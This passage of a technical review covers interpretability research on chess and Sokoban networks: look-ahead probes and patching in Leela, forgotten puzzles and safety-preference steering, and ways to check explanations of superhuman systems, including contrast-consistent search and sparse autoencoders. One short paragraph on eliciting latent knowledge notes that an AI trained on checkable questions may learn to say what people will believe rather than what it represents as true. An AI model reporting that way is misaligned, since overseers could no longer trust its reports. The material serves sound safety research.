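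Jenner and colleagues used their weak-network filter to exclude such lucky successes. p.b. considered a similar filter but expected critics to object that it would select problems that such networks are bad at, and then show that a larger network is bad at them too. That objection is fair if the test measures how strong the network is. The filter is more useful for testing how the network finds the moves it gets right, because it removes problems with an obvious first move. Applying it to the composed problems would show whether the winning chances rise when Leela finds a move that the weak network misses.

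Jenner also said that the study claims only that a particular structure exists in the network and matters in some positions, and that p.b. was attacking a broader claim. He found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but thought p.b. went too far in ruling out a larger role based on such unusual problems.

By the end of the exchange, Jenner and p.b. agreed that Leela relies heavily on stored patterns, and Jenner expects most of its parameters to hold such knowledge. Neither believes that the network runs a general search algorithm with little chess knowledge. They still disagreed about whether the spectrum from patterns to algorithms has a meaningful turning point. p.b. argues that a network that had learned to search would need less stored knowledge and would begin to discard it, as small networks sometimes do on simple tasks. Jenner doubts that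 such a point exists, but thinks that if it does, Leela has not reached it.

### Three claims in one word

Part of the dispute comes from the word "look-ahead", which can mean that a network represents future moves, that these representations cause its choice, or that a general procedure computes them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

There is fairly good evidence, mainly from the probes, that Leela represents future moves in the selected puzzles. The objection that it may only be recognizing patterns does little to weaken this claim, because if a stored pattern specifies that a rook will go to h4, the network represents that move, however it learned to do so.

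The interventions show that information stored on the future move's square affects the network's choice of move, but this information could be a fact about the current board. The evidence for look-ahead would be stronger if researchers gave the network a different future move and it changed its first move to match. In his AXRP interview, Jenner said the team had no such result.

The claim that Leela computes future moves with a general procedure has the least support. Leela relies on the same attention heads in many kinds of puzzle and appears to handle the 3rd and 5th moves in similar ways. But the role of these heads changes with the type of puzzle, and the composed problems suggest that any such procedure often fails in unfamiliar positions. p.b.'s objection is therefore strong against a general procedure, though Jenner and colleagues' definition of look-ahead doesn't require one.

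### What stronger evidence looks like in Sokoban

Researchers have better evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The networks in these studies are small and recurrent. They run the same three layers three times before every move and keep their activations from one move to the next. They learned by trial and error, without an external search or a built-in model of the game.

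In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using them when acting. They trained simple probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Together, the probes' predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

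They then edited these plans in levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Random vectors of about the same size served as a control.

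| Edited plan | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and made by hand. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a harder test on standard difficult levels. Editing the direction of a box changed its next move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without immediately trapping the box.

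Extra computation also improves the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more and more accurately. The other study found that pausing for six steps at the start raises the success rate by 4.7%. The network also gains time on its own by walking in circles before it touches a box. Its plans improve faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to pause for six steps removes about 75% of the early circles. The network would not need this time if it recognised a pattern at once.

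Taufeeque and colleagues went further and read part of the procedure from the network's weights. Besides the rules that extend paths from boxes and targets, they found a mechanism for choosing between paths. When two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When they cut the connections responsible, both stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other training runs. Making the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

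This is good evidence of a general procedure, because the same rules build paths for arrangements of boxes that are new to the network. But some of the generality comes from the design, because a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere on the board and a recurrent one repeats its computation. Sokoban also has no opponent, and its rules are much simpler than those of chess.

Even here, the evidence for internal search is mixed. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that its network does not generate several complete plans and pick the one with the highest value, because it found no such values. Taufeeque and colleagues later argued that the strength of a path's activations works somewhat like a value, because it determines which of two paths survives.

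### Which of these tests would work on Leela?

Editing the plan is the most useful test to copy. Cruz's positions with two promising lines would suit it, because the experimenter knows both the 1st and the 3rd move of each line. The probe of Jenner and colleagues scores a square $y$ by comparing its activations $h_y$ with those of the 1st move's target square, $h_{t_1}$. The following change would raise that score:

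$$h_y \leftarrow h_y + \alpha\,U^\top V h_{t_1}$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are the probe's matrices and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The experimenter would choose $t_1$ and $y$ from the line that Leela ranks lower. If Leela then switched to that line's 1st move more often than after random changes of the same size, this would be much better evidence that it chooses the 1st move because of the 3rd. A failure would be harder to interpret, because probes can also put weight on activations that merely correlate with the plan, as Taufeeque and colleagues found in Sokoban. There, editing the player's path directly worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% through a probe.

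Leela cannot use extra computation in the same way. It runs each of its 15 layers once, and running one again would probably give later layers activations unlike any from training. A commenter on Jenner's post suggested building a chess network that reuses the same layers. Researchers could let such a network run for longer and measure whether the lines of play that probes decode from it become longer and more accurate. Planning may not require repeated layers, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without them.

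Unusual positions are easier to test. Researchers could take a familiar sacrificial combination, add a defender that refutes it, and record whether Leela stops playing the sacrifice. They could also count how often each kind of defence occurs in Leela's training data, which has an open licence. If p.b. is right, Leela should miss rare defences much more often than common ones, even when they are equally simple. If Leela uses a general procedure, it should handle both about equally well.

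p.b. also proposed training Leela further on help-mates, problems in which both players cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. Many patterns from ordinary chess would be useless, because the opponent now makes the most helpful move instead of the best defence. A network with a general procedure for following lines of play could keep most of it and change only how it chooses the replies, so it should need relatively few examples. Jenner expects Leela to learn help-mates faster than an untrained network would, but mainly by reusing things closer to patterns than to search, and p.b. agrees that the result would be hard to interpret. It would be more informative to train Leela only on short help-mates and test it on longer ones, and to check whether the new skill depends on the same attention heads as look-ahead in ordinary puzzles.

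## Does the network play the solution it has computed?

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues extended the tests to puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They found thousands of what they call forgotten puzzles, in which the correct move is the network's first choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The latest version of their paper, from November 2026, concludes that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles and that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution in the last layers. There is good evidence that Leela sometimes represents a winning line without playing it, but weaker evidence that a preference for safe play is the cause.

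### Reading a move choice from every layer

To see what the network would play at each layer, Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. (Logits are the scores that a network converts into probabilities.) Each layer of a transformer adds its result to its input, so activations at different layers have roughly the same format. Researchers can therefore skip the remaining layers and pass a layer's activations to the part of the network that produces the output. For Leela, this gives a probability for every legal move, as if the network had stopped at that layer.

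The standard lens does not work on Leela because of how Leela normalises its activations, which means rescaling the numbers on each square to a fixed average and spread. Most modern language models normalise a copy of the activations before each step and leave the running total alone. Leela normalises the running total itself, twice in every layer:

$$h' = \text{LN}\bigl(a\,h + \text{Attn}(h)\bigr), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \text{LN}\bigl(a\,h' + \text{MLP}(h')\bigr)$$

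Here $h$ is the list of activations on a square, LN is the normalisation, Attn is the output of the attention heads, MLP is the output of the multilayer perceptron, and $a$ is a constant of about 2.34. Activations taken after layer 5 would normally pass through 18 more normalisations, each with its own learned scaling, before reaching the network's output. Sandmann and colleagues therefore keep all the later normalisations, but set Attn and MLP to zero in the skipped layers and remove the constants that these layers would add. Keeping the constants in the normalisations changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

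Some researchers instead train a small decoder for each layer to predict the network's final output. This method would be unsuitable here because the training penalises any disagreement between a layer and the final output, and forgotten puzzles involve exactly that disagreement.

Sandmann and colleagues played each layer's move choices in a tournament and against other programs on Lichess. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

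| Moves read from | Elo in the tournament | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2099 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until layer 11, and then increases by more than 1,100 Elo points in three layers. The last layer alone adds about 600 points, so the full network should score about 97% against a version that stops one layer earlier.

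The lens only detects information in the form that the output uses, so the network may have worked out more by the middle layers than the lens's low rating there suggests. Jenner and colleagues found that the 3rd move's target square matters most around layer 10, where the lens plays like a beginner.

The lens may also show a future move as a present one. In one puzzle, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a white pawn captures it, and Black's rook mates on h6. The idea is the same as in Jenner and colleagues' main example. At layer 12, the lens gives 52% to playing the rook to h6 immediately and only 28% to the knight sacrifice, which rises to 88% in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the rook move looked attractive in its own right. But it is also the third move of the solution, and the lens doesn't show whether the activations on h6 represent an immediate move or a later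 one.

### What happens in a forgotten puzzle

In the paper's main example, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The lens gives this move 88% at layer 12, but the final output gives it 6% and gives a higher probability to a quiet queen move that leaves Black losing. The paper works through five other cases in detail, and the table compares four of them with the main example.

| Solution | Highest earlier probability | Layer 13 | Final output | Leela's choice |
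|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1, forcing mate | 88% (layer 12) | 31% | 6% | Queen to c8 (37%) |
| Rook takes on g4, winning material | 88% (layer 10) | 61% | 12% | Rook to f1 (40%) |
| Queen takes on c8, forcing mate | 73% (layer 5) | 54% | 29% | Queen takes on a7 (64%) |
| Rook takes on g7, winning the queen | 83% (layer 10) | 51% | 32% | King to f1 (53%) |
| Queen takes on b1, forcing mate | 63% (layer 0) | 57% | 36.0% | Pawn to b5 (36.1%) |

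The cases differ in how bad the mistake is. In the second, Stockfish rates the position after the rook moves to f1 as about equal, so Leela misses a win but keeps a sound position. In the last, the two moves are practically tied.

To collect many forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues started from the same Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues and again used a weak network to remove easy ones. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so that it could finish the combination if given the start. These filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

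The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, meaning that the player has less material at some point in the line than at the start. This does not by itself show that Leela forgets sacrifices in particular, because the filters select for sacrifices. Leela's replacement moves are more informative, since the solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead.

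A puzzle counts as "forgotten" if the correct first move ranked first at some earlier layer, even if the network never solved the puzzle. This can happen without any calculation, because the early layers tend to rank captures highly. In the main example, the queen capture already has a probability of 46% after layer 0. The correct move still ranked first at layer 13 in only 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, or about 3,800. In the others, Leela already ranked another move higher by then, perhaps for reasons that are usually good but did not apply in that position.

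The last layer also changes the top move from wrong to correct more often than from correct to wrong. In 23.3% of the solved puzzles, or about 5,500, the correct move ranked first only at the last layer. The late layers sometimes favor sacrifices, too. In one solved puzzle, Black gives up a bishop on h2 to win material through a discovered attack. The lens gives this move a probability of 23% at layer 11, 51% at layer 12 and 67% at layer 13, and the final output gives it 93%.

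Sandmann and colleagues applied the lens to four Leela networks besides T82, of different sizes and with 10 or 15 layers, and found forgotten puzzles in every one.

### Is look-ahead still present?

Leela might drop the correct move because its look-ahead fails in these positions. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main tests from 2024 on the forgotten puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues first patched one square at a time. As in solved puzzles, patching the 3rd move's target square has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. This effect fades after layer 11, as the 1st move's target square becomes more important. The effects are somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which they attribute to the correct move's low starting probability, since this leaves less room for it to fall. They count look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the 3rd move's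 target square does more damage than 95% of patches on random squares. By this standard, look-ahead is present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test.

The attention head L12H12 also behaves as before. One of its weights carries information from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st. Removing this weight lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing it has a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the main example, removing it lowers the mating move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

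Probes identify the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones. Probes on a network with random parameters are also less accurate on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves. The experimenters have to give the probe the target square of the correct 1st move, because Leela outputs a different move. The 79% therefore measures how well a probe can identify the 3rd move of a line Leela doesn't play, given that square.

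Sandmann and colleagues, who were not on the original team, obtained results very similar to the 2024 findings on solved puzzles, using Leela's original network instead of Jenner and colleagues' retrained version. They also found the same signs of look-ahead in positions where Leela does not play the move in question, so these signs are not merely a by-product of a move the network has already selected. The replication is not fully independent. Sandmann and colleagues built on the original code and used the same weak network to choose and alter positions, so any bias from these would carry over.

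They also tested four attention heads that Cruz had identified. L12H17 and L13H3 show the same pattern as L12H12, while L11H10 and L11H13 show no visible effect. This fits Cruz's finding that the two heads in layer 11 matter when all three moves land on the same square.

This evidence does not show that look-ahead produced the correct answer at the earlier layer. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues selected the 2,068 forgotten puzzles where the network shows look-ahead and still ranks the correct move first at layer 13. They then removed the one important weight in L12H12 and used the lens again.

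| Removed weights | Correct move no longer on top at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The 3rd-to-1st-move weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The 3rd-to-1st-move weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

This is the best evidence that Leela can work out a solution and then not play it. It covers about 900 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and some of those would have changed after removing any weight, because the correct move often ranks first by only a small margin. Sandmann and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, since other heads may carry the same information.

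The value output complicates this account. At the start of a forgotten puzzle it gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. In the main example it gives 1.4%, although the lens had given the mating move 88% two layers earlier. Once the correct first move is on the board, the average rises to 75.6%. Among the positions that result from different moves, the one after the solution gets the highest winning chance for the player in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles.

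Sandmann and colleagues point out that the policy and value outputs agree with each other. A position's value should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the network is to play each move:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m)$$

The winning chances calculated this way are 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value output gives directly. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has a 16.9% probability and leads to a position with a 75.7% chance of winning.

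But the value output learned from games played with search, and search finds the winning move in nearly all of these puzzles, so a network that had recognised the win should predict a win. Either the last layer keeps information about the win from reaching either output, or the earlier layers favoured the move without establishing that it wins. Reading the value output from earlier layers could help decide between these explanations.

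### A late shift towards safe play

To explain why Leela drops the correct move, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kind of move each layer favours. They used the evaluation terms from Stockfish 8 that McGrath and colleagues had used for their probes, but they did not look for the terms in the activations. They calculated how much each legal move changes a term $c$ and averaged these changes, weighted by the probabilities that the lens reads from layer $\ell$:

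$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

Here $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. Suppose one move improves the safety of the player's king by 10 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and another worsens it by 20. If a layer gives the first move a probability of 70% and the second 30%, the average change in king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 centipawn. If a later layer gives them 90% and 10%, the average is 7, so the later layer puts more weight on king safety.

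Sandmann and colleagues calculated four such averages in 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The late layers also play far better chess, so this shift may simply be an improvement. To test whether it causes the forgotten puzzles, the researchers steered the network against it, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations. They calculated the direction $\hat g$ in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final output's preference for a term, averaged over ordinary positions. They then changed the activations $h$ on all 64 squares:

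$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat g$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. A negative $\alpha$ steers against the preference.

They tested this on a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, in which Leela had to find every move of the solution. They chose the strength of the change on a random half of the puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The best result came from weakening Leela's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, with the change applied after layer 13, which raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With $\alpha = -0.5$, the same change recovered 71.7% of the separate, larger collection of forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting.

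### Did training ask for the safe move?

Leela's policy output was trained to match the result of a search rather than to solve puzzles. To test whether this training rewards the quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had produced the network's training data. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

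Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the mistake is a failure of the network rather than of its training objective. These positions probably never came up in training, and what Leela learned from more ordinary ones works badly in them. The researchers also report that layer 13 is closer to the search result than the final output is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected these puzzles for having a wrong final output. Layer 13 is closer in only 7.3% of solved puzzles.

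With search, the full engine corrects nearly all of these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues also tested a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13. The table shows how often each version plays the solution's first move in forgotten puzzles.

| Search budget (positions) | Final output | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
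| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Forgotten puzzles therefore cost the engine some search effort but rarely the right move. A network that plays without search has no such correction.

### Does the preference for safety cause the mistakes?

Steering shows that Leela's choice in these puzzles depends on a direction related to safety. Sandmann and colleagues go further and call learned safety preferences a primary cause of forgotten puzzles. But puzzles reward aggressive moves, so making any network more aggressive might help it solve more of them, whether or not it had already found the solution.

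The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The published percentages imply that these make up roughly 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles in the general collection, and that the other 280 or so are forgotten puzzles. So for nearly half of the newly solved puzzles, the lens had detected no earlier solution that the steering could recover.

Steering worked better on the forgotten puzzles in this collection, recovering 62.4% of them, as expected if it uncovers solutions the network had already found. But the correct move probably starts with a higher probability in forgotten puzzles than in those no layer solved, so a smaller increase is enough to make it the network's top choice. Comparing puzzles in which the correct move has the same final probability would remove this advantage.

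Sandmann and colleagues also steered with 50 random vectors, choosing the strength in the same way. On average, these did much worse than the safety-related directions, so disturbing the network is not enough to produce the same effect. This control is only weak evidence about aggression, however, because a random vector is unlikely to make a network consistently more aggressive or more cautious.

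The comparison with other Stockfish terms is more informative. The researchers used the data to select among all the terms, layers and strengths, and the selected term was safety-related in all 200 splits. They also checked whether the terms merely reflect whether a move is a capture, check, sacrifice or quiet move. Terms that separate these types of move more clearly tend to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related terms steer better than this relationship predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other terms. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, is only slightly above the prediction.

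So steering does more than favour captures and checks. It could still work by making the network favour attack in general, since two of the successful terms measure the player's own threats and the weakness of the opponent's king.

Another result suggests that steering weakens a late override. Steering after layer 2 works almost as well as steering after layer 13, and in the 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovers, the correct move's probability hardly changes in the intermediate layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds appears in the last layer. But the researchers calculated the steering direction from its effect on the final output, so a late effect is partly built into the method.

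It is also uncertain how much steering harms the network's play. The best setting failed on 129, or about 1.5%, of the puzzles that Leela had solved before, and the best early setting failed on 186. These losses are small, but they come from puzzles, where a forcing move usually wins. In ordinary positions most sacrifices fail, and a network that gives less weight to threats may play worse. A tournament between the steered and unsteered networks would show whether the late preference for safety is a bias or good judgement that happens to fail in puzzles.

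Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism behind the safety preference. They ran the steering and look-ahead experiments on a single network. Stockfish's terms evaluate only the position after one move, so they may not match what Leela represents. Lin and colleagues' account of the mate in one that the newer network BT4 missed has a similar gap.

It is also unclear whether safe play is a fixed tendency that competes with look-ahead or partly a result of it. In another position, Lin and colleagues traced BT4's response to a threat of mate on h7 by the opponent's queen and rook. A feature for knight moves encodes that a knight can defend h7, and the network plays that move. This defensive move depends on what the opponent could do next, much as an attacking move does.

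Two experiments could test the causal claim more directly. Researchers could steer the network while removing the important weight in L12H12. If steering recovers solutions that look-ahead had found, removing the weight should undo many of the recoveries. They could also steer the network on the altered boards from the patching experiments, where a small change has made the original solution a mistake. If the network then stops playing the sacrifice, it is still using what it has computed about the position. If it plays the sacrifice on both the original and altered boards, steering has only made it more likely to play sacrifices.

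## How can an explanation be checked when the network plays better than people?

An explanation of a network's move involves two claims, one about chess and one about the network. In one of the grandmasters' puzzles, AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5. According to Schut and colleagues, this draws Black's pawn to h6, where it later makes a queen sacrifice possible. That claim is about chess, and its truth doesn't depend on AlphaZero. The second claim is that AlphaZero chose the move for this reason. Players weaker than the network cannot settle either claim by judgement alone. There are several ways to test the first, but few of them help with the second.

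### What the game itself can settle

The simplest explanations can be checked against the rules of chess. A program can prove that the rook's check on h4 is mate by going through every reply. It can also label any number of positions for a property that the rules define, which is how Lin and colleagues tested some of BT4's features. But many chess ideas, such as king safety, have no exact definition, so a feature that matches no such label may be noise, a familiar idea, or an idea that people don't have.

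Endgame tablebases are databases that give the proven result, with perfect play, of every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves by each side, and even strong players can't find a plan in long stretches of them. A tablebase proves that a move wins, but it doesn't give a reason that a person could use in other positions.

When there are too many pieces on the board for a proof, a deeper search can test both a move and the reason given for it. The explanation of the bishop move can be tested by having an engine evaluate the queen sacrifice twice, once with Black's pawn where it stands and once with it back on h7. If White does equally well in both positions, the explanation is wrong. A person can run this test without playing better than AlphaZero. It works less well for quiet advantages, where the two evaluations may differ by less than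 the engine's usual error. Moving the pawn also changes other features of the position, such as the shelter of Black's king.

A search guided by AlphaZero's own network may share that network's errors, so a different engine provides a better check. But engines are not fully independent of each other. Recent versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network, which its developers train on data from the Leela project. If Stockfish and Leela evaluate a long-term sacrifice similarly, both may be making the same error.

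The experiments with the student network and the grandmasters tested concepts rather than single moves. Neither the network nor the grandmasters received the concept vector, so their progress is weak evidence about whether AlphaZero relies on it.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and tablebases | A line wins by force; a feature matches an exactly defined fact | Whether the network uses that fact |
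| Deeper search | A move is good, and stops being good when a certain piece moves | Whether the network chose the move for that reason |
| A different engine | The evaluation does not come from one network's error | Why either engine prefers the move |
| Student network | Positions grouped by a concept help a learner | Whether people already know the concept, and whether the teacher uses it |
| Expert players | An idea makes sense to people and is new to them | Whether it is the network's idea or a story that fits the move |

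### From a good reason to the network's reason

Running the network on the altered board tests whether its output depends on the feature that makes the move work. Suppose the search shows that the queen sacrifice loses when the pawn is on h7 instead of h6. If the network still gives the sacrifice a high probability, its choice didn't depend on the pawn being on h6. If the probability falls, the output does depend on the pawn, but perhaps only because a pawn on h6 usually goes with a weaker king.

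An explanation can also be right about why the network chose a move even when the reason is bad chess. BT4 missed a mate in one partly because of a pawn on g2 that had nothing to do with the mate. Engine analysis would not support the pawn as a reason to reject the mate, so someone who kept only the explanations that an engine confirms would discard this one.

Only experiments on the network's activations can show how it reached a move, but they also leave gaps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three findings that researchers tend to conflate: that a network contains some information, that it uses the information, and what a particular component does with it. A probe can show that the information is present but not that the network uses it. A reader's comment on *Extracting Performant Algorithms* compares this to reading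 properties from a computer game's memory that the game's code never calculates.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the gap between the second and third findings with an example from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence a brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbed circuits further along, so its effect overstated the region's own contribution. Ablating an attention head in a network can instead understate its contribution, because later components sometimes make up for the missing head.

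Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a component does, then predicting what should change and what should stay the same. For the attention head L12H12, one could build a board where the rook mates on h3 instead of h4. If the head carries information from the future move's target square, its largest weight should start from h3, and heads that follow bishops should hardly change. A wrong prediction would count against the explanation even if removing the head damaged Leela's play.

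The right unit of explanation is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can split the same network's activity into features in more than one way. Retraining one from a different random start can produce different features, although together they cover much the same directions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that a network's original neurons are already sparse and easy to describe. That may not hold in chess, since the three players who rated BT4's original units found them much less consistent than transcoder features. Even so, an explanation based on neurons and one based on features could both pass every check in the table for the same move, because those checks test the explanation's claims about chess, not how researchers divided up the network.

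Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that researchers often accept interpretability methods because the results seem plausible, without testing them rigorously. This is especially risky with a superhuman player. People find familiar ideas plausible, so researchers are likely to accept explanations that use known concepts and reject those that use the unfamiliar concepts they hoped to discover.

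### Looking for knowledge without human labels

Most probes need labels, and nobody can label positions for an idea that no human has. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about language models, describes the same difficulty: it can be easier to measure how well a strong system performs a task than to find out why.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it internally represents as true when people cannot check the answer. Training the system on questions that people can check does not guarantee this, because it earns the same reward for saying what people will believe as for reporting what it represents as true.

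Readers of the AlphaZero preprint soon connected it with this problem, because comparing chosen and rejected lines requires no human labels. Collin Burns, who had studied the problem in language models, has argued that unsupervised methods for finding concepts should also work on superhuman systems. The hope is that knowledge has a recognisable structure, so that searching for that structure would find the knowledge even if people don't share it.

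Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search, looks for this structure in pairs of opposite statements. It takes the model's activations for a question answered "yes", $x^+$, and for the same question answered "no", $x^-$. It then fits a probe $p$, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to minimise

$$\bigl(p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1\bigr)^2+\min\bigl(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\bigr)^2$$

averaged over many questions. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would cost 0.25 per question. A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one scores a perfect zero, and it needs no labels to get there.

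Many other probes also get a perfect score. Suppose the question is whether White is winning. One probe gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the queens are on the board, and the reverse when they are off. Its two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so its score is perfect, but it has only detected the queens. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the paper on the work described in the talk, proves that arbitrary features can meet the method's consistency condition. In its experiments, unsupervised methods often produced a probe for some other prominent feature instead of knowledge.

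Many directions pass the same test, so the main difficulty is finding the one the system uses. The search for concepts in AlphaZero has this problem too, because many vectors satisfy its comparisons. The method picks a sparse vector, but AlphaZero need not store its ideas in the sparsest way.

Chess would be a good place to study this problem because researchers can withhold answers they already have from the method being tested. They could run an unsupervised method on endgame positions and then use a tablebase to check whether the direction it finds separates wins from draws. Positions in which the side with more material cannot win would show whether that direction tracks the result or only the material. Failure would be a clear warning against relying on the method in positions that no tablebase covers, though success would not guarantee that it works there.

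### Are sparse autoencoders better at finding unknown concepts?

A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of features without anyone naming a concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this makes it better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones.

Sparse autoencoders did badly in two large evaluations. In one, researchers trained classifiers to answer 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's activations. The other evaluation covered 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts more accurately than sparse autoencoders did, and prompting was better at making a model write about them. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders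 a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start with a concept someone has already specified. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage there because its reconstruction loses some information in the activations. But a classifier for basketball players can't be used to find other concepts worth looking for. Their main counterexample is a study of news headlines, in which researchers selected the autoencoder features that predicted how many readers a headline attracted, and a language model described each feature. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

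In the last step of this procedure, researchers can check whether the effect is real by taking a feature's description, such as "mentions a protest", and labeling the headlines for it directly. They no longer need the activations, so an unreliable feature does little lasting harm.

Peng and colleagues consider the objection that the most important problems, such as steering a model, involve known concepts. They answer that many fields also need to find out which concepts matter. Their definition of "unknown" raises a more serious objection for superhuman chess. They count a concept as unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar, so readers' interest in surprising headlines would count. Their check also depends on a language model or a person recognising what the texts have in common. If a chess feature stood for an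 idea that no human has, the procedure would fail at that step.

Their argument therefore supports using sparse autoencoders to find which familiar ideas matter, but leaves open whether the autoencoders can find new ones. In chess, researchers may be able to test a feature without naming it. They could take a feature that nobody can describe and compare positions that are alike in material and pawn structure but differ in whether the feature is active. If deep search showed that a certain kind of sacrifice works much more often when the feature is active, the feature would carry useful information about chess. Lin and colleagues published rule checks for only a tiny share of BT4's features, so there are many candidates to test.

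### Has this produced discoveries outside board games?

For a discovery to be convincing, researchers would have to find something in a network that experts did not know, and then confirm it with an experiment or new data.

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, comes closest. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells. Prima Mente used Pleiades to analyse these fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, and trained a classifier to tell the patients from the rest.

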